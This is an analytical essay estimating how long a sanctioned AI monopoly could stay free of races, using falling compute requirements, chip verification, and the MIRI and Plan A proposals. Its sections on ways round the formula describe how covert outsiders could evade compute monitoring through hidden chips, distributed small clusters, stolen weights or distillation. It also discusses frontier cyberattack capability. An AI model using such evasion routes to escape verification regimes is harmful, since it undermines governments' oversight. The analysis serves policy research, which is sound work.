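# How long an AI monopoly could last: falling compute requirements and the chips outside its control

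## What would end a monopoly on advanced AI, and how can its time be estimated?

In a monopoly on advanced AI, governments let only one authorised project, or a small group of monitored developers, build AI systems beyond the present frontier. Such an effort is a *sanctioned project*. Everyone else is an *outsider*, including states that never joined, companies that ignore the rules, criminal groups, and secret programmes run by the members themselves. No country has set up such a monopoly, but researchers have drafted several plans that would lead to one or to something close to it. All of these plans share a weakness. The computing power needed to build an AI system of a given ability falls every year, so outsiders with far fewer chips will later be able to build systems that at first only the sanctioned project could build.

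A monopoly on advanced AI would give its holder more time for safety work. A developer with close rivals loses a month of its lead for each extra month it spends on safety, and the leads are short. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, they thought the next actor would likely catch up in a couple of years. A sanctioned project without rivals could stop at a worrying test result and spend one year or even five finding the cause. The *race-free period* is the time during which the project can stop like this without being overtaken, because no outsider can reach dangerous capability.

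Every estimate of that period must state its *danger threshold*, the level of capability that outsiders must not reach. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, uses a broad definition. He counts a system as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can do catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop a system that can, or if someone could modify it into either. Scher and colleagues set a higher threshold, artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The choice of threshold affects the estimate because outsiders might manage to build a system that automates AI research years before they could build a superintelligence directly, and could then use that system to help develop one.

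### Compute, chips and ideas

Compute is the processing that AI requires, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to make a model, and chip speed is the number of operations per second. Analysts usually measure speed against the H100, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia and rated at 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI. They convert other chips into *H100-equivalents* (H100e), the number of H100s with the same processing speed. One H100 running at full speed for a year performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 130 H100s could perform in a year at full speed, or about 260 at half speed.

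Running a finished model (inference) takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett says training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. A monopoly that depends on keeping chips away from outsiders therefore mainly stops them from *training* dangerous models. Once outsiders have a finished model, inspectors must find and watch far more chips, because even a small cluster can run it.

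Governments can count chips because chips take up space and draw power, and few firms can make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on how states could check each other's AI development, argues that frontier AI requires compute, that large clusters are easier to detect than data or algorithms, and that a state can withhold chips because they cannot easily be copied. Barnett adds that a handful of factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips, that a handful of suppliers provide their most specialised inputs, and that most of the world's AI processing power sits in relatively few large data centres. The count is still imperfect, because tracking new production is much easier than finding chips that dealers have already sold on, and smuggled chips leave few records. The *excluded stock*, meaning all the AI chips that outsiders can use, openly or secretly,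 can therefore only be estimated, with a margin of error.

Inspectors cannot track ideas as they can track chips. A better training method may fit into a few pages of text or a few hundred lines of code, and anyone who has read it can use it without appearing in a shipping record. Such methods are a large part of why training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper chips and better algorithms both contributed to the fall.

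Pilz and colleagues separate two consequences of this trend. Under the *access effect*, a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. Under the *performance effect*, a fixed budget buys more performance each year, so those who spend most stay ahead. A sanctioned project would benefit from the performance effect and could keep its lead over outsiders for as long as it kept building. But the access effect would still give outsiders more capability each year, and if a certain capability is enough to cause a catastrophe, an outsider who reaches it is dangerous however far ahead the project is. Pilz and colleagues note that the project could use its stronger models to build defences, but they warn that in fields such as biotechnology an attacker may have the advantage even against superior systems.

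### Two proposals

A November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would halt frontier AI development. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster faster than 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices, would have to sit in a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, because better algorithms could otherwise raise capability despite the compute limits. The halt might last decades. In the draft, the conditions that could end it include a strong record of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and a globally monitored development project that proceeds cautiously. A sanctioned project would therefore come at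 the end of the halt, but the halt would need protection from outsiders from the start.

The other proposal lets development go on. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario of a policy called Plan A. In the launch post, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can audit, make all AI research public, and allow dozens of companies to advance together, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, both governments raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same pace, then hold it for some years at about the level of the best human experts while these systems work on alignment.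 The planners expect to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Assuming a cheating government hides the other 1.5 per cent, they calculate that its covert project would need somewhat more than a decade to become decisive.

Plan A is not strictly a monopoly, because many developers sell competing products, but it faces the same limit. *Introducing Plan A* gives this as one reason for finishing within a few decades. It says that a system which now takes a data centre the size of a city may later need only the hardware of a university department, and that no government could then be sure another was not hiding enough of it. Publishing research makes this problem worse, because a covert project could learn of each new method as soon as the monitored companies did. MIRI's draft would suppress the research itself, which it admits restricts scientific freedom. The two plans rest on different assumptions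 about how far anyone can slow the fall in compute requirements.

### The basic formula

A simple model turns these considerations into years. Let C be the training compute that a developer would need today to reach the danger threshold. Let S be the training compute that outsiders can put into one run, and let g be the *catch-up rate*, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. After t years the requirement has dropped from C to C divided by g multiplied by itself t times. The race-free period ends when the requirement has come down to S. Solving for the number of years, T, gives:

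**T = ln(C/S) / ln(g)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the threshold requires 100 times as much compute as outsiders can obtain. If requirements fall tenfold a year, the gap shrinks to ten after one year and closes after two, so T is 2 years. If they fall threefold a year, T is about 4.2 years. Barnett cites published estimates of g from 3 to 60, and the table applies values of 3, 10 and 60 to three hypothetical gaps.

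| Compute needed today, relative to what outsiders have (C/S) | T if g = 3 | T if g = 10 | T if g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

T depends on the logarithm of the outsiders' chip stock, so even large changes in the stock have a modest effect. At g = 10, taking away nine tenths of the outsiders' compute adds one year, however much they started with, and taking away half adds less than four months. The catch-up rate g also enters through a logarithm, but that logarithm divides the whole expression, so changing it lengthens or shortens T proportionally. Slowing g from 10 to 3 lengthens T from 2 to 4.2 years in the example. To gain as much by seizing chips while g stayed at 10, inspectors would have to cut the outsiders' compute by a factor of about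 155. A government that overlooks half of the hidden chips therefore loses a few months, whereas one that plans for g = 3 and meets g = 10 loses more than half of the time it counted on.

MIRI's draft limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100e. Scher and colleagues point out that if compute requirements fall threefold a year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored also shrinks threefold a year. The safe limit would then fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, or in little more than one year at g = 10. A fixed limit would stay safe indefinitely only if the catch-up rate were exactly 1, meaning no progress at all, which is why the draft restricts research as well as hardware.

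Each of the three inputs involves some difficulty. S is smaller than the total stock of chips outside the monopoly's control would suggest, because it depends on how many chips outsiders can connect, how efficiently they use them and how long they will wait. A cluster at MIRI's limit of 16 H100e would need two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and four years at half speed. Scher and colleagues rely on that slowness, but Barnett warns that it would protect less if outsiders learned to spread one training run over many small clusters in different places. The formula also holds S fixed. If outsiders' compute grew by a factor h each year, through smuggling or their own factories, the denominator would become ln(g) + ln(h) and the period would be shorter.

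Researchers measure g by looking backwards, which makes it difficult to apply to a monopoly. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher separates catch-up progress from *frontier algorithmic progress*, the rate at which better methods raise the best capability that exists. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. It may be faster than frontier progress, since followers know that the goal is attainable and can learn from the leader's model. In a monopoly, nobody may yet have built a system at the danger threshold, so a rate measured on followers could overstate how fast outsiders would approach it alone. The overstatement disappears if the sanctioned project crosses the threshold first and outsiders learn that it has. Outsiders may also gain less than the project from a *scale-dependent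 improvement*, a method that helps only, or mostly, with large amounts of compute.

### Ways round the formula

T applies to outsiders who train a dangerous model from scratch, using steadily less compute, but they may not have to train one. Pilz and colleagues observe that when a developer publishes a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, others can use the model without training it, and that industrial espionage can have the same result. Barnett notes that the parameters of the leading published models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. For an outsider with a copy of a dangerous model, the ratio C/S no longer matters, and the race-free period ends as soon as they have the chips to run it. A state that deleted such a model could hardly prove to its rivals that no copy survived. *Distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on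 the outputs of a stronger one, is a partial shortcut that gives the new model some of the stronger one's ability without repeating all the work.

Outsiders could also get more out of models they already have. Reasoning models do better on hard problems when they run for longer, which shifts some of the compute from training to inference. The formula counts only training compute, so it would not account for a model that becomes dangerous in this way. This matters less if dangerous results take very heavy inference. Barnett allows that only large clusters could supply it in that case, and inspectors would already be watching those.

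A sudden discovery would break the assumption that compute requirements decline steadily. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut these requirements 7.2-fold by itself, which equals nearly two years of progress at a threefold annual rate. In the example with a gap of 100 and g = 3, a comparable discovery would cut T from 4.2 years to 2.4. An approach to AI that barely relied on large-scale computing could close the whole gap at once. Scher and colleagues stress that such a breakthrough might come with little warning, whereas a steady threefold decline would give governments many signs that their agreement was becoming unstable. Barnett counts both continued algorithmic progress and new paradigms among the developments that are almost impossible to reverse.

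## How much computing power does dangerous capability take today?

C, the training compute a developer would need today, depends on which danger a government wants to prevent. Researchers mostly discuss four: serious cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and superintelligence. Models that can write working cyberattacks already exist, and developers cannot rule out that their models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Models also do a growing share of AI research under human supervision, but nobody has built a superintelligence.

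### Four danger thresholds

The best evidence concerns cyberattacks. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so dangerous that it first gave access to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, separates two skills an attacker needs: finding a weakness in software and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it.

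Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had put the two models level, partly because testers had used a weaker, earlier version of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reported a step up over previous models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and every other model tested failed all ten.

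The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the rise may only show that people were searching harder. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic had showcased. If AISLE is right, some of the skill needed for a cyberattack takes far less training compute than Mythos Preview did, and only reliable exploitation required a frontier model in spring 2026.

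Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, software makers would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. A government could reasonably consider such an increase catastrophic or merely serious. If the government considers it catastrophic, the members of a monopoly founded now would already be past the threshold, and T would be the time everyone else needed to reach it.

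For biological weapons, developers define the threshold by how much a model helps people with little training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test that compares novices' success rates in simulating the main steps of an attack with and without a model's help. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion to the draft agreement, notes that AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out that their models substantially help novices with biological and chemical weapons. These statements don't give a value for C, because a company that cannot rule out a capability has not established which model first had it, and a much smaller model might be enough.

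It is harder to say how much computing power AI research takes, because models take it over gradually. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark that requires a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could measure. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

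Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Claude is still some way from replacing the researchers, but after such a steep rise it would be unwise to assume that full automation needs vastly more training compute than companies already use. Scher and colleagues cite forecasts from 2025 whose median dates for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033, and they warn that this automation could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

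No superintelligent model exists to measure. MIRI says that nobody knows how many FLOP one would take, and that the usual forecasting method, *scaling laws*, does not help. Scaling laws relate training compute to a model's average error in predicting text, and translating that error into real-world ability is notoriously difficult. They also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly. Developers have completed runs of around 10²⁶ FLOP without producing a superintelligence, which supports at most a weak lower limit for the methods they used.

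### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Until December 2026, outsiders had to guess how much compute went into the leading closed models. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish said the same day that many of the models had used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

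Public estimates had been much higher. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP days before the disclosure. Changing the formula's input from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ shortens the race-free period by 2.1 years if requirements fall threefold a year, or by one year if they fall tenfold.

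Kaplan's figure has limits as a value for C. It covers only Anthropic, so Sacks may be right about other companies' models. It applies to "most" models, and the exceptions may be the most capable ones. It also leaves out models Anthropic hasn't released. 机器之心 points to three of these in Kaplan's charts, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

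Kaplan's essay also gives reason to doubt that a given amount of compute always produces the same level of ability. Developers first *pretrain* a model to predict text, and then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Their prediction errors after pretraining were almost identical, between 0.902 and 0.904, but their scores on a combined index of benchmarks were 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower error, 0.876, but scored only 137. Most of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning. The compute used to train a particular dangerous model is therefore the amount that one training method required, and another developer may find a method that requires less.

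### Does the disclosure shorten the race-free period?

A day after Kaplan's essay, users of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, began to argue about what it meant for international agreements. One post, backslashN's Shortform (2026), called it "really bad news" for most proposals that rely on verifying compute. Plan A would make research public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit it. If frontier models need so little compute, backslashN argued, unmonitored chips may soon be dangerous or may be already, though backslashN hoped to have misunderstood.

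Another user, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that training a frontier model takes less compute than Plan A's planners thought, and that better training methods are easier to find. Both would help a covert project, so the pause could not last as long.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum about the scale of AI training, objected that backslashN had read too much into the figure. Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, and Nesov thought that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more compute. He argued that what matters for an agreement is how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that Anthropic's next, larger model would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. Both guesses rest on assumptions about chips, prices and model sizes, several of which he revised in the same comment. Thezvi had earlier taken a compatible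 view in *Claude Mythos #3*, attributing Mythos's abilities partly to a renewed increase in model size.

The table converts the competing figures into hardware, assuming H100s operate at half their rated speed for a year.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Origin of the figure | H100s for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Cap in MIRI's draft agreement | 64 |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | Estimate for DeepSeek-R1 | 260 |
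| 10²⁶ | Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 6,400 |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | Nesov's guess for Claude Fable 5.0 | 19,000 |
| 10²⁷ | Sacks's figure for leading models | 64,000 |

On these numbers, backslashN's fear that the danger has already arrived is overstated for very small clusters. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, would take 200 years at full speed to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The fear is more reasonable for a covert programme with several thousand chips.

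Nesov is right that the strongest models matter more than the typical one, but his own guesses are not very reassuring. He thinks that training methods which became available after Fable 5.0's pretraining make compute go about three times as far. If so, a developer using them could match Fable 5.0 with about 10²⁶ FLOP, the same figure that alarmed backslashN. Even without that adjustment, the two figures differ by a factor of three, which amounts to one year of race-free time if requirements fall threefold a year and less than six months if they fall tenfold.

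The point about better methods could matter more, because a higher catch-up rate shortens the whole period proportionally. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. But a low compute figure for today's models does not by itself show that requirements are falling faster than people thought. Outsiders may have overestimated the size of Anthropic's runs from the beginning, in which case C is lower and the catch-up rate is unchanged.

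### Why MIRI chose 10²⁴ FLOP

MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a thousandth of what Sacks assumed was normal for frontier models. MIRI would have preferred to limit capability directly, but a developer can test a model's capability only after training it, and by then the model may be impossible to contain. MIRI limits compute instead because a developer can calculate it before starting a training run and inspectors can check it by monitoring chips.

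MIRI presents the number as a best guess. Since nobody knows where the danger begins, it set the cap well below the frontier of the time and compared the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff. It also gave other reasons for caution. Models not far above the cap, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), were already near the frontier. AI also seemed to be speeding up research inside the companies. And MIRI expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, during which a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce steadily more capable models.

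A low cap is harder to enforce because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips is much harder to notice than one of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000. MIRI accepted this disadvantage and kept the cap in its *Summary* (2026), published in May, along with a limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models.

MIRI acknowledges that the draft rests on two bets. The first is that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP using the methods that exist when the agreement begins. The second is that secret research afterwards would not make it possible to train one with 10²² FLOP, the level below which nobody would monitor training. For runs between the two limits, inspectors would allow only algorithms that predate the agreement.

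Anthropic's figures make the first bet riskier. The cap seemed to lie a thousandfold below a frontier of 10²⁷ FLOP, but it is only a hundredfold below 10²⁶ FLOP, and the margin is smaller still for Claude models trained with less compute. If requirements fall threefold a year while governments negotiate, the hundredfold margin shrinks to elevenfold in two years. If they fall tenfold a year, the margin disappears in that time, and a permitted run could match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today as soon as the agreement took effect. At the rates of 16 to 60 times a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the margin would last only 13 to 20 months.

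How much this matters again depends on the threshold. A cap that allowed everyone to train a model like today's best would still prevent superintelligence, provided superintelligence takes much more compute, but it would not prevent cyberattacks like those Mythos Preview can carry out. The draft also lets people keep using models from before the agreement, including those above the cap, so it could not remove a cyber capability that already exists.

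The disclosure still supports MIRI's choice of a low limit. A negotiator who believed that frontier models took 10²⁷ FLOP might have proposed a tenth of that, 10²⁶, as a safe limit. That would have permitted most of the Claude models released in 2026.

### The final run and the research behind it

All of these figures are for making one model. A company also uses compute for experiments, for generating training data, and for models it never releases, so its whole programme takes far more compute than the run that produces the finished model. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates Anthropic's bill for chips and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion, including the cost of serving its users. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around $1 million. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $100 million, or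 about 1 per cent of Anthropic's bill for that quarter.

A better comparison leaves out the cost of serving users. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares spending on final runs with all spending on research compute at three companies. At OpenAI, which spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, final runs took 9.6 per cent. They took 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

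An outsider must carry out the final training run itself, but how much of the other research it must repeat depends on what it can learn from others. A follower that knows which methods work should be able to skip many failed experiments and put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, which fits this expectation, but Z.ai's was close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. Even MiniMax spent more than four times as much on research compute as on its final runs, and Z.ai spent about eight times as much.

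Followers can also use less compute for the final training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a speculative guess of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's o1, ten times what DeepSeek needed for R1, which nearly matched o1 on some benchmarks. Overall, the essay concludes that followers can reduce compute several-fold by copying methods and training on a leader's outputs, but probably not tenfold across a broad range of abilities.

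The cautious choice when estimating T is to set C to the compute used in the final run, since an outsider may obtain the rest of the knowledge without repeating the research. If outsiders had to repeat research on the scale of Z.ai's, the requirement would be about eight times higher, which would add 1.9 years at a threefold catch-up rate or 0.9 years at a tenfold one. Those delays are on the high side, because a covert group could spread its experiments over many small clusters and run them over several years.

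Under Plan A, a covert project could read which experiments had failed and save its chips for the final run, but under MIRI's ban on research, an outsider would have to do much of the work alone. The same would be true of any threshold that no one had yet crossed. For instance, an outsider trying to build the first superintelligence would have no working system to copy and would have to use chips on the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

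## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Published estimates of the catch-up rate range from less than 2 to about 60 a year. Researchers cannot observe the rate directly, so they usually infer it by taking the growth in capability, subtracting the part that extra training compute explains, and calling the remainder algorithmic progress. This remainder also includes the effect of better training data and any error in judging how much the extra compute helped. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to that of economists, who take the growth in output, subtract the part that extra labour and capital explain, and attribute the rest to technology.

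To estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, a researcher needs each model's training compute, release date and some measure of its capability. Anson Ho, who reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI, explains that the training compute is often unknown and that benchmarks quickly become too easy to show long-run trends. That leaves few models to compare, so the choice of statistical method strongly affects the result.

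### Text prediction from 2012 to 2023

The earliest measurements were of image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI compared about a hundred image models in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* and found a faster rate: better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it 2.5-fold a year.

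Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended the method to language. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew how well each one predicted standard collections of English text. They started from an established scaling law:

**L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ**

L is the model's average prediction error, N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from data. Adding parameters or text reduces the error, with diminishing returns.

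This law doesn't account for better methods, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially over time. If a new model with one billion parameters predicts text as well as an older design would with two billion, its effective size is two billion. Effective data works the same way. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

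They tried about 90 versions of this equation and chose one that did well at predicting the performance of models they had left out of the fit. In that version, effective compute doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed for a given prediction error therefore falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which later writers round to three.

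The threefold rate became the standard figure, but it covers only pretraining, not reinforcement learning or any other later improvements. It also implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, larger than any gain Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues observed in their data. Developers introduced better methods and larger models at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

Parker Whitfill found a more serious weakness. The equation assumes that all developers are equally skilled at any one date, although some clearly have better methods and data. Ho acknowledges in the Epoch AI review that the estimate could be much too low or too high for this reason, and that the true growth might be as much as nine times slower. A later calculation with updated data widened the confidence interval to 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

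### Benchmarks on a single scale

How well a model predicts text is a poor measure of the abilities that worry governments. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead measures capability with 38 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. No model had scores on all of them, so the paper estimates one capability number for each of 179 models and one difficulty number for each benchmark. A model's predicted score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the two numbers, and is 50 per cent when they are equal. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

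They then divided each model's capability into a part due to compute and a part due to everything else:

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, researchers need models that one developer built in the same way at several sizes. Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models each, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell roughly sixfold a year, since exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

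Much of the uncertainty comes from k. Suppose better methods raise capability by 0.3 points in a year. A developer with last year's methods would need 4.5 times as much compute to get the same improvement if k is 0.20, as in the Llama 2 family, and 12 times as much if k is 0.12, as in the Llama 3.1 family. The full calculation gave a rate of 4 with Llama 2 and 20 with Llama 3.1, and the confidence intervals for the three families range from 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

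They also estimated k from all models at once, using the same data, and got a lower rate of between 2.7 and 3.5. This probably underestimates progress, because newer models tend to be both larger and better made, so some of the gains from better methods are counted as gains from compute. Their simple regression on compute and release date gave a rate of 20.

### One line for each level of capability

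In MIRI's December 2025 analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher estimated the rate of decline in the smallest amount of training compute that had ever produced a given capability score. This method avoids estimating k. The analysis used models released between 2023 and 2025 and Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute. The scores came from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks at the time, published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

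Scher set a threshold every five points on the index. For each threshold, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, plotted their compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, and fitted a straight line. The line's slope is the catch-up rate at that level of capability.

The rate was about 11 at 15 points, about 9 at 20, 210 at 25, about 17 at both 30 and 40, and almost 30,000 at 45. From 50 points upward, each line was based on at most two models, and Scher gave these levels no weight in the average. Scher weighted the other levels by judgement and averaged their slopes, which gave a rate of 57, rounded to 60 in the title. The median of all the slopes gave a rate of 16.

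The line at 45 points rests on six models that appeared within a seven-month period in 2025. Without it, and with Scher's other weights unchanged, the average rate drops from 57 to about 25, so the median of 16 is the more trustworthy summary of these data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues had used almost the same method in an appendix. Their rates ranged from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, and they considered the method unreliable because it had so little data. Scher objected that their preferred estimate has the same problem, since it takes k from only twelve Llama models. Scher has a point, but it shows only that both methods are weak.

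As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B surpassed it with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an eleventh as much. At that pace, requirements would fall about 47-fold in a year. But Scher had picked two unusually efficient models, and a single pair is weak evidence of the general trend.

After taking other studies into account, Scher expected a rate of 20 for the following year rather than 60, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. One critic of the analysis preferred a lower figure, but the two made similar predictions when they used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as a baseline. That model had scored 65.9 points in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher expected that a year later someone would reach 65 points with a twentieth of that compute, and the critic expected about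 a thirteenth.

### Objections to the higher rates

Some of the steepest lines may begin with models that were trained inefficiently. Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 have a reputation for making up for weak methods with very large training runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released about a week after Grok 3, reached the same 45-point level with far less compute, according to the estimates, although training methods did not improve tenfold in that week.

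The critic argued that these two models produced most of the result. Scher repeated the analysis without them, and the average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but pointed out that removing what amounted to one influential model had changed the average considerably.

Closed models cause a related problem. Scher left out OpenAI's o1, which had plausibly reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, because there was no good estimate of its compute. Including it could have made the line less steep. Public estimates for closed models may also be too high, as they typically were for the Claude models that Kaplan described. If researchers overestimate a closed leader's compute but know how much its open followers used, they will exaggerate how fast requirements fall.

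Random errors push the result in the same direction. Scher's method uses the lowest compute figure at each level, so a mistakenly low figure often determines the line. Early versions of the analysis gave rates such as 200 until Scher found wrong entries for two small models.

Because of these problems, a government should choose the rate in the formula for T to suit the model whose compute it uses for C. If that model is wasteful, outsiders can remove the waste quickly, so a high rate is appropriate at first. If the model is already efficient, a high rate would count savings that its developer has already made.

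Another objection is that a new model may equal an older one's benchmark score without being as useful, because developers increasingly train for the tests and test questions leak into training data. The Artificial Analysis index also includes tasks that require models to operate software tools, which hardly any developers trained models to do in 2023. Scher accepted that leaked questions and training for the tests were important limitations.

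Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for signs of such tuning by comparing benchmarks that AI companies quote in their publications with benchmarks they do not quote. Models appeared 0.12 points more capable on the quoted ones. This difference could be due to chance, and it is small compared with the 0.55 points that the best models gain in a year. The comparison would not detect training for whole classes of exam-like questions, because that could raise scores on quoted and unquoted benchmarks alike. An outsider whose model improves only on such questions is no closer to a working cyberattack.

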